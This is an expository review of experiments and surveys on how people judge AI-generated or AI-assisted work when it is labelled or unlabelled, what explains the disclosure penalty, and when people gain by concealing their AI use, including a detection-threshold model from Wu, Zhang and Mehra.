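Doubts about quality explain part of the penalty, but Zehnle and colleagues found that some resistance remains even when the AI performs as well as the human. Glessmer reports that Schilke and Reimann found people trusted an AI working alone more than a person who used AI, which doubts about quality don't explain either.

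The inference can also be mistaken. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), readers who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions of news headlines as 0.23 points more accurate, out of 6, than the originals. An AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points.

The best test of whether perceived effort matters varies how hard the AI seems to work. In *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues had 60 Chinese students rate 78 AI-made paintings. The labels credited some to human artists, some to ordinary AI and some to "SuperPainter", a fictional program said to have cost 500 million yuan and to spend 30 to 40 minutes on each painting. The students found SuperPainter's paintings more creative, beautiful and delicate than the ordinary AI's, but did not like them detectably more. They rated the supposedly human paintings highest.

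Perceived effort therefore seems to matter, but a cost of 500 million yuan also suggests a better product. A cleaner test would compare a slow AI with a fast one that cost the same.

Other results make effort an unlikely main cause. Todasco and Cesare's readers thought a story took far less work when it carried an AI's name, but liked it about as much. Wenger and colleagues' participants thought AI's replies took more effort than human ones and still mostly chose humans. Fang and colleagues note that their null result seems to contradict the effort heuristic, the tendency to value things by the work they took. But they asked whether disclosure was necessary, not what a text was worth.

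### Authenticity and mediation analysis

Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty on creative writing to perceived authenticity, based on mediation analysis. This method estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable, called the mediator.

In *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, Messingschlager and Appel (2023) showed each of 176 Germans one of four abstract pictures, credited to either a human artist or an AI. Participants rated how much they appreciated the picture and how capable its maker was of feelings and experiences. The AI label lowered the second rating by 1.58 points out of 5. Among people who saw the same label, each extra point on that rating went with 0.44 more points of appreciation. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.70 points of lost appreciation, which seems to come from people seeing the maker as less capable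 of feeling.

But the label barely changed appreciation, which averaged 2.53 for the AI and 2.54 for the human. In the analysis, a positive direct effect of the label (+0.68) offsets its negative indirect effect.

Perhaps the AI's lack of feeling did lower ratings by 0.70 points, and something else, such as novelty, offset the drop. Or perhaps viewers who happened to like the picture assumed that its maker had a richer inner life, in which case the indirect effect would be an illusion. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so they know that the labels changed beliefs about the maker. They could not assign the beliefs at random, so the analysis can't show whether the beliefs affected liking or liking affected the beliefs. An experiment would have to change the beliefs directly to show that.

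Mediation analysis also has trouble separating possible causes that move together. The *Online Appendix* to Raj and colleagues' paper describes an experiment with 2,753 readers in which the AI label affected every possible cause the researchers measured. Humanness, emotional response, meaningfulness, authenticity and effort could each account for the whole penalty when tested alone, but they can't all be the sole cause. Readers who thought less of a story probably rated it lower on nearly everything. Authenticity held up well in the later experiments, and a feeling that AI threatens human identity could not account for the penalty in the two that tested it. Still, the evidence doesn't single out authenticity as clearly as the paper's summary suggests.

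Sahebi and colleagues' email experiment is a more direct test because it varied how much of the work remained the sender's own. Trust fell far less when AI had only refined the sender's ideas than when it had written everything, which fits the authenticity explanation.

### A mind that means it

If people object to AI because it lacks a mind, they should object most when it claims to have feelings. Rubin and colleagues found this pattern with empathetic replies.

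The same explanation predicts little or no penalty for practical ideas. Zhang and colleagues had 102 students rate 60 possible uses for materials such as resin. Labelling the ideas "AI" or "human" made no detectable difference to how novel or useful they seemed. For usefulness, the data were about five times as likely if the label had no effect than if it did. For novelty, the ratio was less than two, which is weak evidence. The result doesn't isolate the effect of AI lacking a mind, because people may also think AI is good at such tasks, or not care whether a use for resin expresses anyone's personality.

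Changing people's beliefs about AI's emotional abilities has had less effect than this explanation implies. Raj and colleagues gave some readers an article about AI's impressive emotional capabilities, which had raised belief in those capabilities in a preliminary test. The penalty was no smaller than for readers of an article about AI's reasoning or about quantum computers. Perhaps the article persuaded them only that AI can recognise emotions, not that it can feel them.

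PsyPost's *People ascribe intentions and emotions to both human and AI made art* describes an experiment in which viewers saw intentions and emotions in both kinds of picture, but felt stronger emotions in response to the human-made ones.

### Breaking an unwritten rule

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann develop their earlier idea that disclosing AI use lowers trust because it makes a way of working seem less legitimate. They divide legitimacy into judgements of whether a practice is normal, whether the person is doing the job properly, and whether the conduct is right and sincere. They argue that disclosure damages these judgements by lowering perceived typicality (how usual the behaviour seems), commitment (how dedicated the person seems) and authenticity.

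They began with written interviews, asking 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance, a human resources manager, had told them she was using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The 76 who found this socially inappropriate then explained how it violated each kind of legitimacy. Some wrote that it wasn't common practice, others that the manager was "taking the easy route", and others that candidates deserved sincerity. ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how much it concerned each theme, and the researchers checked its scores.

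| Question about | Typicality | Commitment | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | 5.63 | 3.36 | 3.01 |
| Doing the job properly | 2.28 | 6.80 | 2.30 |
| Right and sincere conduct | 2.13 | 3.33 | 7.89 |

The pattern is neat partly because the questions suggested some of the answers. People who are asked how an action violates a standard of sincerity are likely to write about sincerity. The interviews show that people can express these concerns and what words they use, but not how often they would think of them unprompted. The other 54 people, about four in ten, had no objection.

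In the second study, an experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted it, and the rest saw only a spinning loading wheel. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it (d = 0.46). Participants who saw the disclosure also rated him as less typical, less committed and less authentic.

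Schilke and Reimann propose that these judgements come in a set order. People first notice, quickly and without much thought, that the behaviour is unusual. This prompts them to look harder, and they conclude that the director cares less about the job and is less sincere, so they trust him less. A mediation analysis and a repeat of the experiment were both consistent with this sequence.

The same data fit other explanations, though. Tested alone, typicality accounted for a loss of 0.37 points of trust, authenticity for 0.52 and commitment for 0.63, although the whole loss was only 0.43. The three therefore overlap heavily, and may partly reflect one bad impression of a director who let ChatGPT write a dismissal letter. When the researchers tested all three together, typicality had almost no link of its own with trust. They took this to mean that typicality works through the other two. But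 the result would look much the same if people distrusted the director for seeming uncaring, regardless of how unusual he seemed. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their design doesn't establish which judgement leads to which, because they measured the three without manipulating them.

Studies that vary the circumstances but keep the use of AI the same provide stronger support for the norm explanation. In *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, for example, Li and Lu (2026) found that the reason a news outlet gave for using AI images changed how people responded to them. The norm explanation also fits the near absence of a penalty among software engineers who use AI themselves.

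People also seem to treat AI use as an offence. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up something of their own to punish peers who had used a language model, and they punished heavier use more. Merely expecting worse work would give them no reason to do this.

If Schilke and Reimann's explanation is right, the penalty should weaken as AI use becomes routine, because people will no longer see it as abnormal. Their 2025 finding that frequent AI users penalise disclosure as much as others do doesn't fit that prediction well, but people may use AI daily and still believe that others don't consider it normal.

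### What readers think "AI-generated" means

Some of the penalty comes from what people imagine a vague label means. Altay and Gilardi tested this in their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, by telling some of them what "AI-generated" meant before they rated ten headlines. All but one group saw labels on the AI-written headlines.

| What the researchers said the label meant | Change in ratings compared with no label |
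|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | None detectable |
| A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft | None detectable |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

The ratings combine accuracy and willingness to share on six-point scales. People who received no explanation reacted almost exactly like those told that AI had done everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation, with no human supervision. When asked directly, readers given no explanation agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11 out of 7) and least that it had chosen the topic (3.29). They seem to assume that a person chooses the topic and AI writes the article, with no one checking the result.

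This is a reasonable guess from a two-word label, but Altay and Gilardi say it is rarely true of major news organisations, which mostly use AI in more limited and supervised ways.

Small changes in a disclosure's wording change people's guess about how much the AI did. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". Word order also matters. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had written a comment and polished it with AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that AI had written it under a person's supervision. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024), ratings of essays and stories fell most when the disclosure said that AI had generated new content.

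The assumption may also explain why crediting a person alongside the AI did not improve people's judgement of Raj and colleagues' stories, since the label left unclear how much the person had contributed.

Better wording can't remove a penalty that has another cause, however. Schilke and Reimann's participants lost trust even in people who said that AI had only proofread their work, which leaves little room for imagining full automation. Headline readers mainly need to know whether a competent person has taken responsibility for the facts, and a definition can tell them that, whereas people reading a colleague's work are also judging the colleague.

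### Prejudice or good sense

One possible explanation is that the whole penalty is prejudice, since changing a painting's label doesn't change the painting. The philosopher Alfred Lessing argued similarly in 1965 that a forgery looks no worse for being a forgery, so discovering that a painting is forged is no reason to find it less beautiful.

Zhang and colleagues have some of the best evidence for prejudice. They asked 120 students to choose between paintings credited to a company's own artists and paintings credited to AI. Half were told that the company wanted AI to help its artists, and half that it might use AI to replace many of them. Both groups favoured the human label, but the second group was less likely to call the AI's paintings creative, beautiful or delicate. A company's staffing plans can't make a picture less delicate. (Some students may have been voting against the job cuts,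 since they thought they were taking part in a real product evaluation.)

The opposing view is that people value where a thing came from as well as what it looks like. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* describes an experiment in which people judged a copy of an artwork after hearing that the artist, the artist's assistant or a forger had made it. They valued the forger's copy least, perhaps because they disapproved of forgery. But they also valued the assistant's copy less than the artist's, even though the artist had signed both and both would sell for the same price. Ellen Winner, one of the psychologists behind the study, thinks people believe they can read "the traces of the artist's mind" in a work.

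Winner also calls this a magical belief, so the fact that people care about origin doesn't show that they should. The philosopher Denis Dutton gave a better reason to care about origin in 1979. He argued that a work of art is also a performance, and that part of what we admire is somebody's achievement. On this view, a listener is right to admire a pianist less after learning that an engineer sped up a dazzling recording, even though the sound is the same. Likewise, a reader who admired a sonnet's ingenuity can admire the poet less after learning that ChatGPT wrote it.

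Another reason comes from economics, and it applies to messages as well as art. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that a demanding qualification can show an employer that an applicant is able if less able people find it harder to get. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea about animal displays in 1975. An apology works the same way, because finding the right words takes thought and people who aren't sorry are less likely to bother. If AI can write a moving apology in five seconds, receiving one is weaker evidence that the sender is sorry.

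*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tests two explanations. If people simply dislike AI, a label should make the sender of any message look worse. If the label weakens the message as evidence about the sender, it should make a kind message less flattering and an unkind one less damning. In the study, 280 people imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend, John, who then sent a message thanking them, apologising, bragging or blaming them. Some messages carried the note "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

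| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's warmth ratings by about a point when he was being kind, but not when he was being unkind. His ratings rose slightly when he was bragging or blaming, but that could be chance, since only about 35 people read each version. The study therefore shows that the penalty on warmth varies, but not that using AI makes an insult seem warmer. Participants' explanations were mostly charitable: half of the reasons they gave were that John needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 suggested that he didn't care.

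Overall, people rated John as less competent when the message had the AI label (4.09 against 4.70), and the drop did not differ detectably between the four kinds of message. That is closer to what prejudice predicts, although it is also fair to think that someone who needs help with a four-sentence text is a weaker writer.

The signalling argument justifies doubting an AI-written thank-you note, condolence message or reply that claims to care. Dutton's argument justifies lower ratings for skill and originality. Neither justifies finding a picture's colours duller, or thinking a finished piece of code worse when its quality is obvious. Prejudice, or a bad mood that carries over from one question to the next, better explains those judgements. Even where a lower rating is reasonable, nobody knows how much lower it should be. John was fictional, and these experiments didn't measure whether real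 people who use AI to apologise are any less sorry.

Some penalties are hard to explain by either lost effort or prejudice against machines. Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even for people who used AI only for proofreading, who had given up almost none of the effort or thought that careful work signals. Carnevale and colleagues found one for an advertising employee who used AI only for tasks such as scheduling and had given up none of the creative work. Prejudice against machines also can't explain why people would trust an AI alone more than a person using one. A breached norm can, because people expect a manager to do a manager's work and don't expect that of software.

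Whether that penalty is reasonable depends on the norm. A ban on AI in an exam protects the exam's purpose, so it makes sense to distrust a student who breaks it. But the expectation that colleagues will schedule their own meetings may only be a habit from before AI could do it.

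## What do people assume about content that carries no label?

People mostly assume that a person made unlabeled content. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email, which ChatGPT had written, was a thank-you note from a close friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project.

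The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, another that Alex had sent a chatbot's text unchanged, and a third that either could be true. They told the fourth group nothing, and had not mentioned AI in the recruitment notice or the instructions. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardised score.

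| What readers knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers who did not know whether Alex had used AI rated Alex just as highly as those who knew that Alex had written the email. But the penalty for known AI use was very large (d = 1.69), probably because Alex had contributed nothing to a personal message.

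These figures imply how strongly people suspected AI, assuming that an unsure reader's impression is an average of the impressions they would have if they knew a human or a chatbot wrote the email, weighted by how likely each seems. The "could be either" group's score was 0.26 points below the human score, and the chatbot score was 1.33 points below it, which implies that the unsure readers saw a 19% chance that a chatbot wrote the email. The same calculation gives about zero for the group that was told nothing, and the margin of error allows at most about 6%.

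Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive, since 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. The 19% isn't obviously too low, though. On average, participants had used AI this way on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16% of them, and they presumably wrote other messages themselves on those days. So when the experiment ran in November 2024, the chance that any one email came entirely from a chatbot was probably below 16%. An estimate of zero was still too low, but by less than the 46% figure suggests.

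A second experiment, run seven months later with 654 people, gave the same result for an internship post, a text apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect others of doing so. Readers who were told nothing about who wrote the message also assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. Both experiments used imaginary situations, and a reader with money at stake might be warier.

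Unlabelled AI help can improve a writer's image. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues and then edited an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. Raters scored the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points higher on a 100-point scale for how informative they were, and judged their writers more confident and better educated. In a further study, readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more.

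### When suspicion arises

People become suspicious when they are told that AI and human work are mixed. Three years before ChatGPT, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, showed people short Airbnb host profiles, all written by real hosts. In the first study, they told some of the 389 participants that the hosts had written the profiles and the rest that AI had written every one. Trust averaged 66.6 out of 100 in both groups.

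In the second study, 197 people were told that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. Each additional point of suspicion on a six-point scale was associated with 2.5 points less trust for profiles that had seemed trustworthy in earlier research, and 0.8 points less for those that had seemed untrustworthy. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

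Participants may also have decided that a profile was AI-written because they already disliked the host. The third study, with 208 people, reduces this problem. Jakesch and colleagues first identified human-written profiles that people tended to mistake for AI-written ones, then varied what they told participants. Trust in these profiles averaged 71.1 when participants believed that hosts had written everything, but 66.2 when participants heard that some profiles came from AI and had to judge each one.

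Zhu and Molnar's readers also lived in a world where both humans and AI write messages, but nobody had reminded them of it. Knowing that AI can write emails seems to matter little unless people think of it while reading.

Book buyers sometimes suspect AI authorship unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* covers 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Only 38 (4.4%) alleged AI authorship. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in the other seven categories, which included gardening and American history.

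Of the 36 accusations the study classified, eight relied mainly on the prose style, seven on shallow content, and seven gave no evidence. Only seven cited something more concrete, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, of being AI-generated. Reviewers apparently now use the term as a way of calling a book bad, so their low opinion may often come before the suspicion.

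Books that reviewers accused of AI use ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than others. But a book ruined by such reviews would not have been on the lists, so suspicion may still do harm. The study also misses readers who suspected AI and said nothing.

### How often people guess wrong

People who do think about AI are poor at spotting it. The LinkedIn readers studied by Joos and colleagues were right only 49% of the time, and when unsure they tended to assume that a person had written the post. More detailed instructions to the AI made its changes easier to notice, even when they included a request not to sound like AI, but they also made the posts seem more trustworthy. The instruction that raised ratings most was to add an idea that the original author had never had.

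AI-generated images have become harder to identify. According to Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, American adults correctly identified about 71% of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but 54% of images from models released since 2025.

Training people to spot AI-made images may help mainly by making them less suspicious of real ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 analysts a 30-minute course. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 on real images. If half the images were real, accuracy on the AI-made ones would have risen by only about 4 points.

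### The cost of being wrongly suspected

A photographer can lose trust because a real picture looks too polished. Nielsen Norman Group showed 77 Americans six versions of a made-up consulting firm's homepage, each for ten seconds. The versions differed only in the main image, which was AI-made in three and a stock photograph in the other three. *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), a Pipeline Mag article that is itself labeled "AI-generated", reports that trust did not differ detectably between the two kinds. But participants who thought an image was AI-made rated the whole site lower, whether or not they were right. One dismissed a real photograph as "fake/AI generated".

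That result is weak evidence of cause and effect. Pipeline Mag notes that Nielsen Norman Group did not say how many participants were suspicious or test whether the difference could be chance. As with the Amazon reviews, the low opinion may also have come before the suspicion. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), an experiment with 817 American adults, avoids this second problem because the researchers decided who saw an AI label. They showed both real and AI-generated headshots with and without the label, so some real photographs were falsely labeled. People rated the AI-generated headshots as higher in quality, and the label lowered perceived quality.

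Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that suspicion of AI use can hurt an honest writer. Raising the possibility of AI use lowered impressions of Alex about a fifth as much as saying that a chatbot had written everything. Someone who had written the email themselves would have no easy way to undo that damage.

The consequences are more serious where the reader has power over the writer. Molnar told Dolan that some university teachers see AI in writing that may be entirely human, and pointed to a growing number of lawsuits by students whom colleges had failed or expelled. Like the Minnesota student, they may have had no AI use to disclose.

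### Implied authenticity

Labelling some content as AI-made could make unlabelled content seem more credible, an effect called implied authenticity. Readers are partly right to trust unlabelled content more, because labelling some AI content leaves a smaller share of it in what remains unlabelled.

Suppose a news site carries 1,000 articles, half of them AI-made, and 70% of the human articles and 50% of the AI articles are accurate. Without labels, 600 of the 1,000 are accurate, or 60%. Now suppose the site labels half of the AI articles. The 750 unlabelled articles include 500 by humans, 350 of them accurate, and 250 by AI, 125 of them accurate, so 475 of the 750 are accurate, or about 63%. A reader who thinks the labelling is complete will take all 750 for human work and expect 70% of them to be accurate.

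| Share of AI articles labelled | Accuracy of unlabelled articles | Overestimate by a reader who expects 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10 points |
| Half | 63% | 7 points |
| Nine in ten | 68% | 2 points |
| All | 70% | None |

Readers who assume that unlabelled articles are human-written are wrong most often when few AI articles are labelled, but people are then least likely to think the labelling is complete. The risk is probably greatest at an intermediate stage, when labels are common enough for people to rely on them but many AI articles still lack one.

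The example also assumes that labelled and unlabelled AI articles are equally accurate. But careful publishers are more likely to label, and people spreading falsehoods have reason not to. Suppose 60% of the labelled AI articles were accurate but only 40% of the unlabelled AI articles. Then, of the 750 unlabelled articles, human-written and AI-made together, 450 (60%) would be accurate. Labelled and unlabelled articles would be equally reliable, and a reader who used the label to judge accuracy would be wrong about both.

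In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting fact-checking warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. It disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because readers no longer took a missing warning as a sign of approval.

The most direct evidence about AI labels comes from Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment with news posts. Participants found false claims illustrated with human-made pictures more credible when other posts carried AI labels. They were right that people had made the pictures, but wrongly treated this as support for the claims beside them. The worked example therefore understates the danger in one respect, because even labelling all AI-made content would not prevent this error.

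Labels may also have the opposite effect and make people warier of unlabelled content, because they remind people that AI is in use. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, a reminder was enough to lower the ratings of a message of uncertain origin. In one version of Jakesch and colleagues' third study, AI-sounding profiles carried a "generated profile" label and the others a "regular profile" label. Trust in the "regular" profiles was about two points higher than when participants believed that hosts had written everything, a difference that could be chance. Trust in the same profiles was just as high when participants heard that some profiles were AI-made but saw no labels, so the labels seem to have added nothing. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether readers believe the labelling is thorough.

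### Labels that say "human-made"

People who make things without AI could try to avoid suspicion by saying so, but so far this has helped little. Yang, Liu, He and Chu showed 276 people a product page for either a power bank or a perfume, with a picture marked "AI-generated", marked "human-generated" or not marked at all. According to Pipeline Mag, the human label had no detectable effect on perceived authenticity or on the other two perceptions that the researchers thought might explain purchases. The AI label lowered perceived authenticity by about half a point for the power bank, but the drop for both products combined could have been due to chance. With about 46 people for each combination of product and label, the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. Denying AI use didn't help the advertising employee in Carnevale and colleagues' experiment either.

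A human label can add little if people already assume that a human made the work. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, readers who were told that Alex had written the email thought no better of Alex than readers who were told nothing, but they did think better of Alex than readers who were left in doubt (d = 0.43). In *Label Over Logic?*, commenters did benefit from a human label compared with no label. The premium for human work may therefore grow as suspicion spreads, and should already be higher in places such as universities, where readers are watching for AI.

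It will grow only if people believe the label, and anyone can type "human-made". Zhu and Molnar note that a signal is more convincing when it is hard to fake, easy to check or costly to send. A bare label is none of these. A publisher that promised refunds for any book shown to contain AI text would at least risk losing money.

The label also has to describe the version that people see. Juniper (2026), in *“Always AI-free” says iStock*, pointed out that the picture library iStock promises that people made every image it offers, but encourages customers to remove backgrounds and change the contents with AI. The promise can therefore be false for the edited photograph in a customer's brochure, even if it was true for the original.

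Evidence about how someone made a picture is more convincing than a promise. Social Science Space (2026) gives the example of *Earthrise*, the 1968 photograph of the Earth taken from Apollo 8. Its power depends partly on the astronauts, the camera and the documented mission behind it. Provenance metadata can provide more modest evidence for other photographers. Adobe Research (2026) describes its work on one version, Content Credentials, which a photographer could use to show that a picture came from a camera and which edits followed. That would deal with iStock's problem if the record stayed with the file and the customer's software added its own changes to it.

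Such a record would prove less about writing. It could show that someone typed an essay over three hours, but not whether they were copying it from a chatbot. Drafts, notes and a conversation in which the writer explains the argument are better evidence. These take up the reader's time as well as the writer's, so they suit a thesis better than a thank-you note.

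## When does it pay to conceal the use of AI?

Concealing AI use benefits people when the chance of discovery is small compared with what they would lose by admitting it. Many people who use AI at work seem to be in that position, and a lot of them don't disclose it.

### How common concealment is

The best evidence of undisclosed AI use comes from software that detects AI text in published work, because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through the detector Pangram, which classed 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written. They checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand, and 7 disclosed any use of AI. Some of the team work for Pangram's maker, but an outside test they cite found that it wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts, far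 too few to explain the 9.1%.

Disclosure has been even rarer in scientific journals. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that mentioned AI help with the writing. By early 2025 the share disclosing it had risen to 0.43%, but they estimate that AI use was about 40 times as common. That ratio is rough because their method estimates AI text across a body of papers and can't identify which ones contain it. *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal, asks authors to disclose AI use, yet *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found AI text in 11.2% of the journal's publications by March 2025 and only a few acknowledgements of AI use.

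Disclosure is growing in some fields. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, studied 24 series of economics working papers and found that the share disclosing AI use rose from almost none in early 2023 to about one in five between July and October 2026. Only about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed any AI use. The detector also missed most of the disclosed use, because only one in seven disclosing papers had AI-like prose. Code written by AI, for example, leaves no trace in an introduction. Counts of flagged papers therefore miss a lot of hidden use, but they also include papers whose authors used AI for light editing and saw no need to report it.

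*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that about 79% of freelancers used AI, and that the most common practice was to mention it only if the client asked.

Evidence from offices is weaker. Cyberhaven, a security firm that tracks the movement of data in hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees use AI through personal accounts, though some of their managers may know this and not mind (Claims Journal, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees admitted to concealing how they use AI (HR Grapevine, *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?*, 2025). But about three in four American office workers told the software company Atlassian that they were open about their AI use with managers and colleagues (Atlassian, *New research shows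 honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*).

Someone who mentions some uses and hides others could truthfully put themselves in both groups. Surveys are also a poor way to measure a habit that people are embarrassed about. *Underreporting of AI use* reports a survey of 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. The students put their peers' use 30 points higher than their own. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, notes that they could have understated their own use, overestimated other people's, or both.

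### The reasons people give

The most obvious reason to hide AI use is fear of judgement. Among Australians who had used AI for work, 36% said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, 28% were unsure whether their use was allowed, and 25% said they wouldn't hide it (Technology Decisions' *Majority of office workers use AI at work despite policies*). In Deloitte's survey of 25,000 British workers, 63% worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. That worry gives workers a reason to hide AI use even from managers who approve of it.

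Others don't think they are hiding anything. Many of the freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' study compared AI to Microsoft Office, and assumed they could use it when a client wanted a large order at a low price on a short deadline. One said that if clients didn't mention AI, "I assume that's a silent 'yes'". People also seem to think AI deserves less credit than a person would. Fang and colleagues describe research by Draxler and others in which writers were less likely to acknowledge help from AI than from a human collaborator.

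### Working out when concealment pays

In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model how people who post content on a platform such as YouTube choose whether to disclose their use of AI.

Suppose a creator has made a video with AI that would earn $100 if nobody knew AI was used. With an AI label, the video earns only a fraction f of that amount. If f is 0.8, the creator gets $80.

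If the creator says nothing, the video earns the full $100 unless the platform detects the AI. If it does, viewers mark the video down for both the AI and the concealment, so it earns only a fraction k of the $80 it would have earned if labelled. If k is 0.5, the creator gets $40. With a 20% chance of detection, the creator earns $88 on average by saying nothing (80% of $100 plus 20% of $40), which is more than the $80 from disclosing. With a 50% chance, the average falls to $70, and disclosing is better.

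Calling the chance of detection b, concealment pays when

b < (1 − f) / (1 − kf)

The threshold is the cost of disclosure divided by the cost of discovery. In the example, that is $20 divided by $60, or one third.

A fine for not disclosing AI use adds to the cost of discovery. If the fine is p and the unlabelled video is worth v, the denominator becomes 1 − kf + p/v. In the example, a $50 fine raises the cost of discovery to $110 and lowers the threshold to 18%. The table applies the same calculation to penalties from earlier sections, with k = 0.5.

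| What the label lowered | Loss from the label | Threshold without a fine | Threshold with a fine of half the item's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of creative writing | 6.2% | 12% | 6% |
| Clients' trust in a designer | 20% | 33% | 18% |
| Clicks on adverts made by AI | 31.5% | 48% | 27% |
| Purchases after a sales call | 79.7% | 89% | 57% |

The first two rows are only illustrations because they use ratings and trust, not money. Still, the more an audience punishes disclosure, the more likely detection has to be for disclosure to be the better choice.

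The results also depend heavily on k. Exposure lowers value more than disclosure does, but nobody has measured well how much more. If exposure removed all of a work's value, the threshold for creative writing would be 6%. If it left the work worth only a tenth less than disclosure would (k = 0.9), the threshold would be 40%.

For an ordinary email, the chance of discovery is probably below all of these figures, since recipients rarely suspect AI unless something prompts them. Hwang and colleagues note that freelance platforms provide no detection tools. Concealing AI use in a single message therefore usually serves the sender's narrow self-interest.

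Concealing AI use benefits people less reliably over a career. Someone who conceals it in 20 pieces of work, each with a 2% chance of discovery, has a 33% chance of being discovered at least once. If one discovery taints the other 19 pieces, the odds are already at the threshold for the $100 video. Discovery can also have much worse consequences than a lower rating. Gloucestershire Police in England dismissed a member of staff who had used AI against the force's rules and used personal accounts to get around blocked sites.

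### Where the example simplifies

The full model has many creators, and f varies between them because some audiences mind AI more than others. Creators can also choose not to use AI, which takes more time or money. The platform's commission and the cost of production don't appear in the threshold because they are the same whether or not a creator who uses AI discloses it.

Wu and colleagues assume that the platform detects AI more than half the time, which is more often than most readers do. They also assume that human creators can correct a false detection for free, and that viewers do not discount unlabelled work.

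People's beliefs may not lead to the behaviour the model predicts, either. Under the model, a creator who thinks detection is likely should disclose. But nearly two-thirds of the freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' study believed that clients could spot AI use most of the time, and many treated this as a reason to say nothing, since the client presumably already knew. The clients were much less sure, rating their ability to spot it at 3.11 out of 5, so these freelancers risked exposure without realising it.

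### What the platform gains and creators lose

Wu and colleagues use the model to ask when a platform should require creators to disclose AI content. The alternative is to label whatever AI content the platform detects, without asking creators to disclose it or punishing them if they don't.

A disclosure rule raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. If AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages creators from using AI without increasing viewers' engagement by much. If AI content is excellent, labels put viewers off material that would have made the platform money. In between, the rule discourages AI use mainly among creators whose audiences dislike it most. The fine that is best for the platform also changes as AI improves. It starts high enough to stop concealment completely, then falls enough to allow some, and finally drops to zero.

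Creators as a group always earn less under the rule, which follows almost directly from the payoffs. Without the rule, a creator who uses AI sometimes escapes the label and faces no extra penalty for concealing it. With the rule, the same creator must either accept the label every time or risk a larger loss. Creators who don't use AI earn the same in both cases.

That last part is an assumption. Creators in the model don't compete with one another, so a human illustrator gains nothing when rivals have to label their AI pictures. The model also doesn't count viewers' interest in knowing what they are watching as part of anyone's surplus. The result shows that disclosure rules leave people who use AI worse off, but it can't show that the rules are bad for creative workers in general.

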